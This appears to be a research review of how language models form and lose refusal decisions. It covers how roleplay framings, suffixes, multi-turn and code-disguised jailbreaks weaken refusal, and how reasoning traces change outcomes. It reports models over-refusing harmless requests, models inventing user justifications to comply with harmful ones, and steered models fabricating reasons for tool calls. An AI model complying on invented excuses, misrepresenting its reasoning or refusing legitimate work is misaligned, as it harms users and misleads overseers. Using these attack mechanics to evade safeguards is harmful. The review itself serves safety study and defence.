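If the harm check runs too early, signs of harm should be missing from the layers where it runs. If the model decides at the template tokens, the request's tokens may show clear signs of harm while the template tokens show little sign of refusal. If there is no single moment of decision, a refusal may begin to form and then be overridden by later computation.

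| Explanation | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal at the template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model never recognises the harm, or does so too late | Weak, at least until the upper layers | Weak |
| The model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it | Strong | Weak |
| The model starts to refuse but something overrides it | Strong | Rises, then falls |

The best explanation for why roleplay framings work is that the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it. Requests disguised as code, and some that build up over a conversation, fit the first row better. The evidence for an overridden refusal is weaker and comes mostly from adversarial suffixes and a few other attacks.

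### Eight versions of a roleplay framing

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, an August 2026 study of four open models. The researchers took harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They put both versions into four fixed framings, such as an academic analysis or a historical case study. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, averaged over the four framings, with the ranges reflecting differences between models and test sets.

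In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the plain prompts also had a short system message that the framed prompts lacked, which could explain part of the fall. A second experiment treated the system message the same way throughout. It divided each framing into a persona before the request, a scenario around it, and a suffix with instructions after it, and tested all eight combinations. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B:

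| Parts of the framing | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Suffix | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and suffix | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and suffix | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

Each part has a small effect alone and a much larger one in combination. For example, the scenario raises the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 points by itself, but by 39.4 points when the suffix is already present. The size of this interaction is uncertain because the automatic judge marked about 16% of its labels as doubtful. In the worst case, correcting those labels could remove the interaction.

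The suffix is the most informative part for studying timing because it comes after the request. Adding it to a prompt with a scenario raised harmful answers by 46.5 points, so in many cases the outcome could still change after the model had read the whole request.

### How much of the harm signal survives

To see what the framing changed, the researchers compared hidden states at the request's tokens and at the template tokens that open the reply. At each place, they subtracted the average state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. Call this difference r for the plain requests and d for the framed ones. The projection score is

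ρ = (d·r) / (r·r)

A score of 1 means that the framed difference is as strong as the plain one along the original direction, and 0 means that nothing remains along that direction. Here is an invented example in which each hidden state has only two numbers:

| Position | r | d | d·r | r·r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (4, 2) | (3, 2) | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Reply opening | (2, 4) | (1, 0) | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |

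The score can fall because the difference shrinks or because it changes direction. In the second row, d is 0.22 times as long as r and their cosine similarity is 0.45, so the score is 0.22 × 0.45, or about 0.1.

The measured scores were close to these invented ones. They are averages over the last quarter of the layers, given as ranges across the same three models:

| Test set and outcome under the framing | Request | Reply opening |
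|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, model no longer refused | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, model still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, model no longer refused | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, model still refused | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The scores at the request are about the same whether or not the model refused, but the scores at the reply opening are lower when it didn't refuse. This would be expected if the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it. Most of the loss at the reply opening came from the difference shrinking. On AdvBench, the difference kept only 17% to 29% of its original length there, compared with 88% to 99% at the request.

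The high scores at the request are weaker evidence than they seem that the model still recognizes harm. The causal mask prevents the suffix from affecting activations at the request's tokens, and the framing doesn't change the words that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Those words alone could keep the score high even if the model no longer treated the request as harmful. A low score at the start of the reply doesn't guarantee compliance either, since the models that still refused had also lost well over half of the signal there.

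The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, where one framing raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. Requests that switched from refusal to a harmful answer had an average score across all layers of 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the reply.

### Reversing the change

The researchers then tested whether the weakened signal affects the outcome. They added the missing part, r − d, to the hidden states at the reply opening in a single layer. At the best settings, Llama 3.1 8B refused 100% of the harmful requests in all four framings, and Qwen2.5-7B refused between 71% and 100%. In Qwen3-14B, the correction raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points in one framing but only 0.2 in another. These figures are optimistic because the researchers computed the correction from the same requests they tested it on.

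They also ran a stricter test on new requests, reversing only the average change caused by one part of the framing. In framings without a persona, reversing the scenario's effect cut harmful answers by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. But it also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit therefore made the models more likely to refuse in general, rather than only restoring their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

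A narrower edit in Llama was more selective. The researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 (counting from 0) with their outputs for the same prompt without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. But only 14% of the replies to harmless requests in this framing were useful before the edit, so it is hard to tell whether the edit would preserve useful answers.

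For the suffix, the most effective site was the MLP in layer 10, where the same kind of replacement cut harmful answers by 33.3 points. The researchers also screened layers 27 and 28 but selected only sites between layers 10 and 15. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing harm stops affecting Llama's refusals at about the same depth. The framing therefore seems to act while the decision is forming, rather than cancelling a finished decision near the top of the network.

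### How closely recognition and refusal are linked

If a model can recognise harm without refusing, recognition and refusal should be separable inside it. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) disabled the attention heads most important for refusal and looked for a recognition direction that remained and a refusal direction that disappeared. In the early layers of three models, the two directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In the deep layers, they were about as unrelated as random vectors.

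*HARC*, by contrast, found the directions most alike around layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. The studies define the directions differently, since HARC took them from two token positions with every head active. Their results agree for the upper layers but differ below them.

Wu and colleagues then added the recognition direction while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts, half of them requests for a story or description:

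| Model | Replies that treated the prompt as harmful, before → after | Share of those replies that were refusals, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% → 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% → 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% → 96% | 93.8% |

In Mistral and Qwen, making the model recognize harm usually made it refuse. Llama tended to write darker text with a warning, which Wu and colleagues interpret as recognition without refusal. But a dark story is often a legitimate reply to a request for a story, so there may have been no reason to refuse. In another test, Wu and colleagues amplified recognition with the refusal heads disabled and got no refusals at any strength, which was nearly inevitable because refusal depends on those heads.

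A persona could weaken the link by changing the character the model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded three larger models playing 275 roles and found that the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Steering along this axis changed how often persona-based jailbreaks succeeded. This would fit Zhong and Li's finding that a persona vector can suppress refusals. A change of character can't fully explain roleplay framings, though, because scenario and suffix together produced harmful answers 65.8% of the time without any persona text.

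### Training harm and refusal to rise together

HARC's training tests this diagnosis. If framings work by weakening the link between harm and refusal, strengthening the link should help most when the model still recognises the harm, and least when it doesn't. The researchers compared it with ordinary refusal training on the same examples. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | HARC |
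|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, repeatedly rewritten request | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Attack success, persuasive wording | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, request disguised as code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Average attack success | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B improved in the same way, and its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 9.1% to 2.6%.

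The small improvement on disguised code fits the diagnosis. Before training, the hidden states for these prompts were almost perpendicular to both directions, so the training had little signal to strengthen. But ordinary refusal training did about as well against rewritten and persuasive requests, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on linking the two directions.

HARC's clearest advantage is that it made Llama refuse fewer harmless XSTest prompts, whereas ordinary training more than doubled those refusals. Even this advantage may instead come from a separate penalty in HARC on changes to the model's predictions on harmless prompts, which ordinary training lacked. On CoCoNot, a second test of over-refusal, HARC slightly raised Llama's rate, from 7.4% to 8.1%.

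### Requests whose harm the model doesn't register

Requests disguised as code best support the explanation that the model never recognises the harm. In HARC's measurements, the model's internal states at the end of these requests looked much like those for harmless prompts, and its states during the reply showed less harm than during ordinary harmful replies. Encoded text may be a more extreme case, because a model can't detect harm in a request it can't decode.

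Harm can also become harder to detect when a user approaches it gradually. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines five such conversations with Llama 3 8B and a version trained to resist jailbreaks. The researchers kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received. With more turns, a probe generally classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful.

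This result does not fit a simple timing fault, because the earlier turns were available from the start and their presence made the reply look harmless. Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly identical readings, so the effect came from the content of the turns, not their format.

The evidence comes from only five conversations, and the probes were trained on single exchanges. They classified more than 99% of new tokens from such exchanges correctly, but a long conversation may change the hidden states in ways that make the probes misclassify tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues show that context changes how the model represents a harmful reply, but not that the model no longer detects the harm at all.

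Less direct wording can have a milder version of the same effect. In Karne's data, the harm signal was weaker but still present in the requests that the model answered. Recognition is a matter of degree for such requests.

### Refusal signals that rise and then fade

An overridden refusal should leave a strong signal somewhere before the output. Hu, Wang and colleagues report such a signal in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (ICML 2026). They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed in a single key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They copied hidden states from the harmful run into the harmless run, three layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused.

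In Qwen2.5-3B, copying activations at the harmful word had a strong effect from the shallow layers onwards, as expected. At the next token, copying the shallow layers did almost nothing, but copying the middle layers produced the strongest effect. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Forty pairs of requests gave a similar pattern, with the effect moving into deeper layers at later tokens.

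Hu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its refusal soon after the harmful word and that the final token holds only a weaker version. The experiment may exaggerate this contrast, because a state copied into an early token can influence every later token, while one copied into the prompt's last token has fewer chances to act. In the main example, the effect peaks at the token after the harmful word, but that token is also the question mark that ends the request. The peak is therefore compatible with the model deciding after it has processed the whole request.

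The early signal should survive an adversarial suffix because the suffix comes after it. To test whether the signal could reveal attacks, Hu and colleagues built a detector that reads a band of layers at every token, and trained it without deliberately including jailbreaks. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the harmless XSTest prompts, the detector caught 85% to 97% of the prompts with adversarial suffixes in three models, compared with 64% to 83% for a linear probe.

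The mask doesn't guarantee the same result when the attack changes text before or within the request, but the detector still caught at least 98.8% of jailbreaks written in natural language. The signal was concentrated at a few tokens, so detection of these jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers averaged over all tokens instead of taking the strongest response.

These results show that evidence of harm survives an attack, but not necessarily that a refusal does. Copying the states into a harmless prompt caused refusal, but later layers could have produced that refusal from a representation of harm alone. If so, adversarial suffixes would be another case in which the model represents harm without refusing. Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix drew attention away from the request is consistent with this.

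One of HARC's attacks looks more like an override. When another model repeatedly rewrote the request, successful prompts suppressed the harmfulness direction at the request but still activated the refusal direction at the template tokens, and the model answered anyway. HARC measured this at layer 27, so the result doesn't show whether the refusal signal rose earlier and then fell. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces a different jailbreak to competition between attention heads that continue the text and heads that favour refusal, which is closer to an override than to a failure to recognise harm.

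Exploratory measurements by Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, seem to show the predicted rise and fall directly. Across the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, he measured how far the hidden states for a harmful prompt differed from those for a harmless one, then subtracted the difference that paraphrasing alone produced. For plain harmful prompts, this adjusted difference peaked at layers 75 to 77 and fell 6% to 13% by the output. For 60 jailbreak prompts, it peaked at layer 66 and fell 51% by the output.

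The measurements are correlational, and Hoffend notes he didn't test harmless prompts with jailbreak-like formatting. In the jailbreak example he prints, the comparison prompt contains the same harmful question without the jailbreak text. The difference between those two prompts measures the effect of the added text, so the difference may decline in the upper layers for reasons unrelated to harm or refusal.

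## Whether written reasoning changes a decision already formed

A reasoning model writes a trace before its final answer. If it has misjudged a request by the end of the prompt, it can use the trace to restate the request, account for a caveat it neglected and change its decision. Experiments on open models suggest that this seldom happens, although the trace does determine the outcome for a minority of prompts.

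### What a probe can predict before the thinking starts

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured how predictable a model's refusal was before it began to reason. They gave Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and several thousand harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. The researchers then trained a probe to predict the refusal from the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace.

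The probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of up to 88%. A classifier given only the first token itself did little better than guessing. The probe may still have relied on the wording of the request. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts from one test set and 3% of those from another, so a probe could predict some refusals just by recognising which set a prompt came from.

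The researchers trained probes at 20 points along the prompt and found that the signal was weak through most of it and rose sharply near the end. Similarly, in models that reply immediately, Mishra and colleagues could read little about a model's own decision before the end of the prompt.

This rise occurs at the first thinking token, so the probe can predict the outcome before the model writes its reasoning but after it has processed the whole prompt, including any caveat, system prompt or fictional framing. The model may have weighed this context badly, but the result gives no reason to think that it decided before processing it.

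### How often the outcome changes during the trace

To find out how much the rest of the trace contributes, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then generated eight final answers from each shortened trace. If q is the share of those eight answers that refuse, the continuation variance is the average over traces of

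4q(1 − q)

If seven of the eight answers are refusals, q is 0.875 and the result is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. Eight matching answers give 0, and an even split gives 1. If every answer were a coin toss, the result would average 0.875, because eight tosses often split unevenly. The measured variance was below 0.2 in all four models when the trace stopped at 20%, and it fell further as the traces grew longer.

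The researchers conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace, but the average leaves room for exceptions. A coin toss scores 0.875, so up to about 23% of the shortened traces could have been completely undecided if all the others were settled. The formula also compares only answers from the same point in a trace. If all eight answers were refusals at 20% of the trace and all eight were compliant at 100%, the variance would be 0 at both points even though the reasoning had reversed the outcome.

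A sentence-by-sentence analysis partly fills that gap. Three frontier models labelled each sentence in the traces for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither way. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a switch from one side to the other. For each switch, the researchers generated 100 final answers from the trace cut off before the switch and 100 from the trace cut off after it. About 74% of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, and 71% to 92% made no statistically significant difference to the answers. The switches that did make a difference nearly always moved the answers towards the side the text had switched to.

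The researchers also compared the same models with thinking turned on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each condition. Thinking changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. This is a substantial effect if thinking only completes a decision already made. But no model improved on both kinds of prompt. Three complied more often with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Thinking seems to affect these models much as safety instructions in a system prompt do, by changing how readily they refuse in general.

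### Prompts for which the trace decides

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the trace has a causal effect on refusal. They generated five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each trace, and scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance). They then compared the spread of all 25 answers to a prompt with the spread among answers that shared a trace:

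| Model | Average standard deviation, same prompt | Average standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

If the prompt alone determined the odds of a refusal, fixing the trace should have little effect on the standard deviation of the answers. But some of the drop comes from averaging the standard deviations within traces. If 24 of the 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1 by chance, the standard deviation is about 0.20 across all the answers but averages 0.08 within traces.

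Individual prompts provide firmer evidence. For one harmful request, the distilled Llama model wrote five reasoning traces and ten answers from each. It complied in all ten answers from two of the traces and refused in all ten from the other three. This split is very unlikely to be due to chance. The hidden states at the end of the prompt were the same in all five cases, so the difference must have arisen as the model wrote.

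To locate it, the researchers selected 32 such prompts per model and regenerated the rest of each trace from progressively longer beginnings. In the distilled Llama model, which learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, differing mainly in whether they mentioned that someone was asking, led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same two sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Training by imitation may have passed on an association between certain openings and certain outcomes. The first words of the trace would then commit the model to an outcome, as the first words of a reply do under shallow safety alignment.

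GPT-OSS-20B behaved differently on its selected prompts, where the spread shrank gradually over the whole trace.

### Variation between prompts and within one prompt

The two studies mostly measure different things. A probe's AUROC depends on differences between prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same prompt. Both results can hold, as a hypothetical set of 100 prompts shows. Suppose a model always refuses 30 of them, always answers another 30, and refuses the remaining 40 in half of its runs. A probe that gave each prompt its exact probability of refusal would score the three groups 1, 0 and 0.5. If each prompt runs once and half of the 40 end in refusal, the probe's AUROC is 0.92, within the range that Ri and colleagues reported, even though the decision on those 40 prompts was still open when the trace began.

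The standard deviations in the table suggest that few prompts are this open in the two models that both studies tested. An evenly split prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the averages of 0.105 for Qwen3-8B and 0.045 for GPT-OSS-20B would result if about 21% and 9% of prompts were evenly split and the rest were fixed. The share may differ for jailbreaks, which made up more of the harmful prompts in the probing study.

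For most prompts, the model's state at the end of the prompt makes one outcome very likely. For a minority, the early part of the trace determines the outcome. The gradual decisions in GPT-OSS-20B are consistent with the low continuation variance because the 32 selected prompts are unusual and would barely affect an average over thousands.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the trace from that of the hidden states. They took 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama model always refused and steered the model away from refusal under different conditions:

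| Trace | Steering during the answer | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Written anew under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written earlier under steering | None | 48% |

Steering worked less well with the original trace in place than with no trace, so a trace that leads to refusal helps to maintain it. In the last row, the researchers changed only the text of the trace, and nearly half of the refusals disappeared. That would not happen if the decision were already final before the model wrote the trace. But the model still refused in the other 52% of cases after a trace that had led towards compliance, which suggests that the states from the prompt also contribute to refusal. The experiment covers only one model, whose outcome is unusually sensitive to how its trace begins.

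### Decisions about tools and the reasons given for them

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), reasoning models had to decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Probes predicted the choice before the first reasoning token with an AUROC above 0.90 for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. Some choices are easy to predict from the prompt because certain prompts list no tools. The probes became less accurate early in the reasoning trace and recovered by its end.

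The researchers then steered the models towards or away from a tool call, with a vector taken from the hidden states just before the reasoning. The abstract reports that this flipped 7% to 79% of decisions. At the strongest settings, the results were:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
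| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

An unrelated vector of similar size flipped no decisions. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with thinking on than with thinking off, so its reasoning did not make the original decision harder to change. With thinking off, the same intervention flipped 18% to 29% of decisions.

This result is weaker evidence of a decision before the reasoning trace than it first appears, because the steering could have worked by changing the reasoning itself. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from a position before the reasoning, but they applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. Longer reasoning also gave the steering more tokens to act on. Adding the vector only while the model reads the prompt would test more directly whether the decision comes before the reasoning.

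The traces often contained a justification for the flipped decision. In one example, a user asked for a children's song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the user wanted music, not a volume change, but it treated the volume tool as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Two language models classified how the reasoning had changed, and they agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering induced a tool call from Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the trace contained invented facts or intentions. In the other five, Qwen3-4B mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it.

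If a reasoning trace can justify a decision made elsewhere, its text should predict the outcome poorly. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested how well people, language models and probes could predict from a trace whether the final answer to a harmful request would be safe. On one benchmark, a probe on the hidden states of s1.1-7B reached an F1 score of 69 (F1 combines the share of safe answers found with the share of "safe" predictions that are right), compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text and 27 for guessing. A probe could also use the first 20 sentences to predict the safety of answers that came up to 50 sentences later. The probe's advantage was less clear in two distilled DeepSeek models, where one classifier that read only the text ranked the answers slightly better.

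### Reasoning that undoes a refusal

A model can also move toward refusing during its reasoning, then move away from refusing at the end of the trace. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe trained to predict refusals to compute a refusal score at every token of the trace. In models with weak safety training, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed template that closes the trace. Models with stronger safety training showed little or no drop there.

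The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads in the deeper layers. Disabling about 3% of heads brought the success rate of attacks below 10%, which is good evidence that those heads had been suppressing refusals. In models that don't reason, the template tokens before the reply play a similar role to the tokens where the drop occurs.

The score may not measure an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from replies in ordinary conversations, so it may respond to harmful subject matter instead. If so, the models detected the harm throughout but failed to act on it at the end, as they do under a roleplay framing.

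These curves may also explain a pattern that Ri and colleagues measured. The hidden states of traces that ended in refusal and those of traces that ended in compliance were far apart at the first token, close together in the middle and far apart again at the end. If models that go on to comply keep a high refusal score until the closing tokens, their states in the middle of the trace should closely resemble those of models that refuse.

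In other cases, the model invents a reason for complying in its trace and then relies on it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied models trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests in a standard test before that training, and with 60% to 95% afterwards. In 20% to 60% of these failures, depending on the model, the trace contained an innocent explanation that the user had never given, such as that the user worked in security or that the question was hypothetical. More than 85% of those traces also acknowledged that the request was harmful or illegal.

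To test the effect of such sentences, Yong and Bach paused s1.1-7B at 102 of them and regenerated each one until it no longer contained an excuse. They measured the model's hidden states along a compliance direction and a perceived-harm direction. The original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed neither by more than 0.2. Steering the model towards higher perceived harm after an excuse also restored many refusals. The excuses therefore change the model's internal assessment, but the comparison of sentences doesn't show how many harmful answers would have been refusals without the excuses.

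### Deciding before the trace

If reasoning weakens refusals, developers could train models to decide before they reason. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, chose this approach after finding that DeepSeek's distilled models resisted jailbreaks much better with thinking turned off. They trained a small classifier to imitate the refusals of a safer model. They then attached a linear layer to the reasoning model's hidden states for the prompt and trained both so that the layer's output matched the classifier's. The reasoning model also learned from examples to refuse harmful requests without writing a reasoning trace and to reason normally about harmless ones.

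In six models, the success rate on a set of jailbreaks fell from 51–64% to 14–25%. Much of this drop came from the training signal through the linear layer. In the smallest distilled DeepSeek model, the rate was 53.6% after training on the examples alone and 18.8% after training with the full method. An explicit judgment of harm before the trace therefore seems to help, beyond what the model learns from copying refusals.

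The effect of the training on harmless requests is harder to assess. Afterward, the six models refused 7% to 14% of ordinary harmless instructions, and four of them refused more than before. Chen and colleagues took these instructions from a general set, and such requests seldom contain alarming words or depend on a caveat. A decision made before the trace could do the most damage on requests that need some thought, because the model would refuse before working out what the user meant. Models that look safer without reasoning, as in Chen and colleagues' starting observation, may also just be more inclined to refuse. In the comparison by Ri and colleagues, turning thinking off made three models refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones.

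### Models trained to reason over safety rules

OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-OSS-20B, using a method called deliberative alignment. The model first learns from examples to recall written safety rules in its trace and reason about them. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge that takes safety into account. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this difference in training could explain why GPT-OSS-20B settles its open cases gradually, while the distilled Llama model does so in a sentence. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

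The sentence-level data from Ri and colleagues are consistent with this. GPT-OSS-20B switched between leaning towards refusal and compliance 0.32 times per trace, less often than the other three models. But about 28% of its switches significantly changed the odds of refusal, compared with 8% to 21% in the others. Its reasoning influences the outcome more, but doesn't separate harmful from harmless requests any better, since thinking made the model refuse more of both.

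Adding safety reasoning to a finished model gives similar results. Ri and colleagues compared nine methods, five of which are shown here for two models. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts the model answered, followed by the share of harmless prompts it refused:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| Safety reminder at the start of the trace | 68.2% / 13.5% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
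| Training on 1,000 example traces based on safety policies (STAR-1) | 41.0% / 45.5% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| Training on the model's own safe traces | 30.9% / 44.6% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| Rewards for fitting the amount of safety analysis to the risk | 34.7% / 35.0% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| Safety reasoning with repeated preference training | 53.8% / 45.3% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

None of the nine methods improved both figures for any of the four models. STAR-1 made Qwen3-8B much more cautious but made GPT-OSS-20B less cautious, perhaps because the new examples displaced some of GPT-OSS-20B's original safety training. Reminders inserted into the trace also reduced switches between refusal and compliance, by more than 60% in Olmo-3-7B-Think. The reminders were meant to encourage deliberation, but the model mostly continued from the cautious text.

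This is a reason for caution about a remedy Yong and Bach propose that needs little extra data. They mixed 50 STAR-1 examples into the mathematics and science training of s1.1-7B, and the resulting model refused over 95% of harmful requests without losing its reasoning ability. But about 37% of the traces behind its safe answers still contained an invented excuse. The training made the model less compliant without stopping the faulty reasoning, and a general drop in compliance can also lead to more refusals of harmless requests.

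Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that existing training never teaches a model to consider a harmful interpretation and then recover from it. They scored the reasoning traces and answers of four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts. Most traces stayed harmless, and when a trace became harmful, the answer was usually harmful too. They describe such reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a predetermined response. The agreement between trace and answer doesn't show that the response was predetermined, because a trace that determined the answer would also agree with it.

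Their remedy rewards the two parts of the output for opposite qualities. For a harmful prompt, the model tries to maximise

harmfulness of the trace + safety of the answer

In the researchers' first version, the reward for a harmful trace was capped at 0.3. A model that considered a harmful plan in detail and then gave a completely safe answer would earn 1.3, compared with 1 for a harmless trace and the same answer. When they applied the combined reward to the whole output, the traces grew more and more harmful and the answers to harmless requests became less useful. Training became stable once they rewarded the trace and the answer separately.

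The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size, and did about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained by an earlier method. It also resisted attacks that insert harmful text into its reasoning trace. These results are the most direct demonstration that training can teach a model to reverse a decision while it reasons. Developers would have to hide these traces from users, because the method rewards the model for writing harmful material in them.
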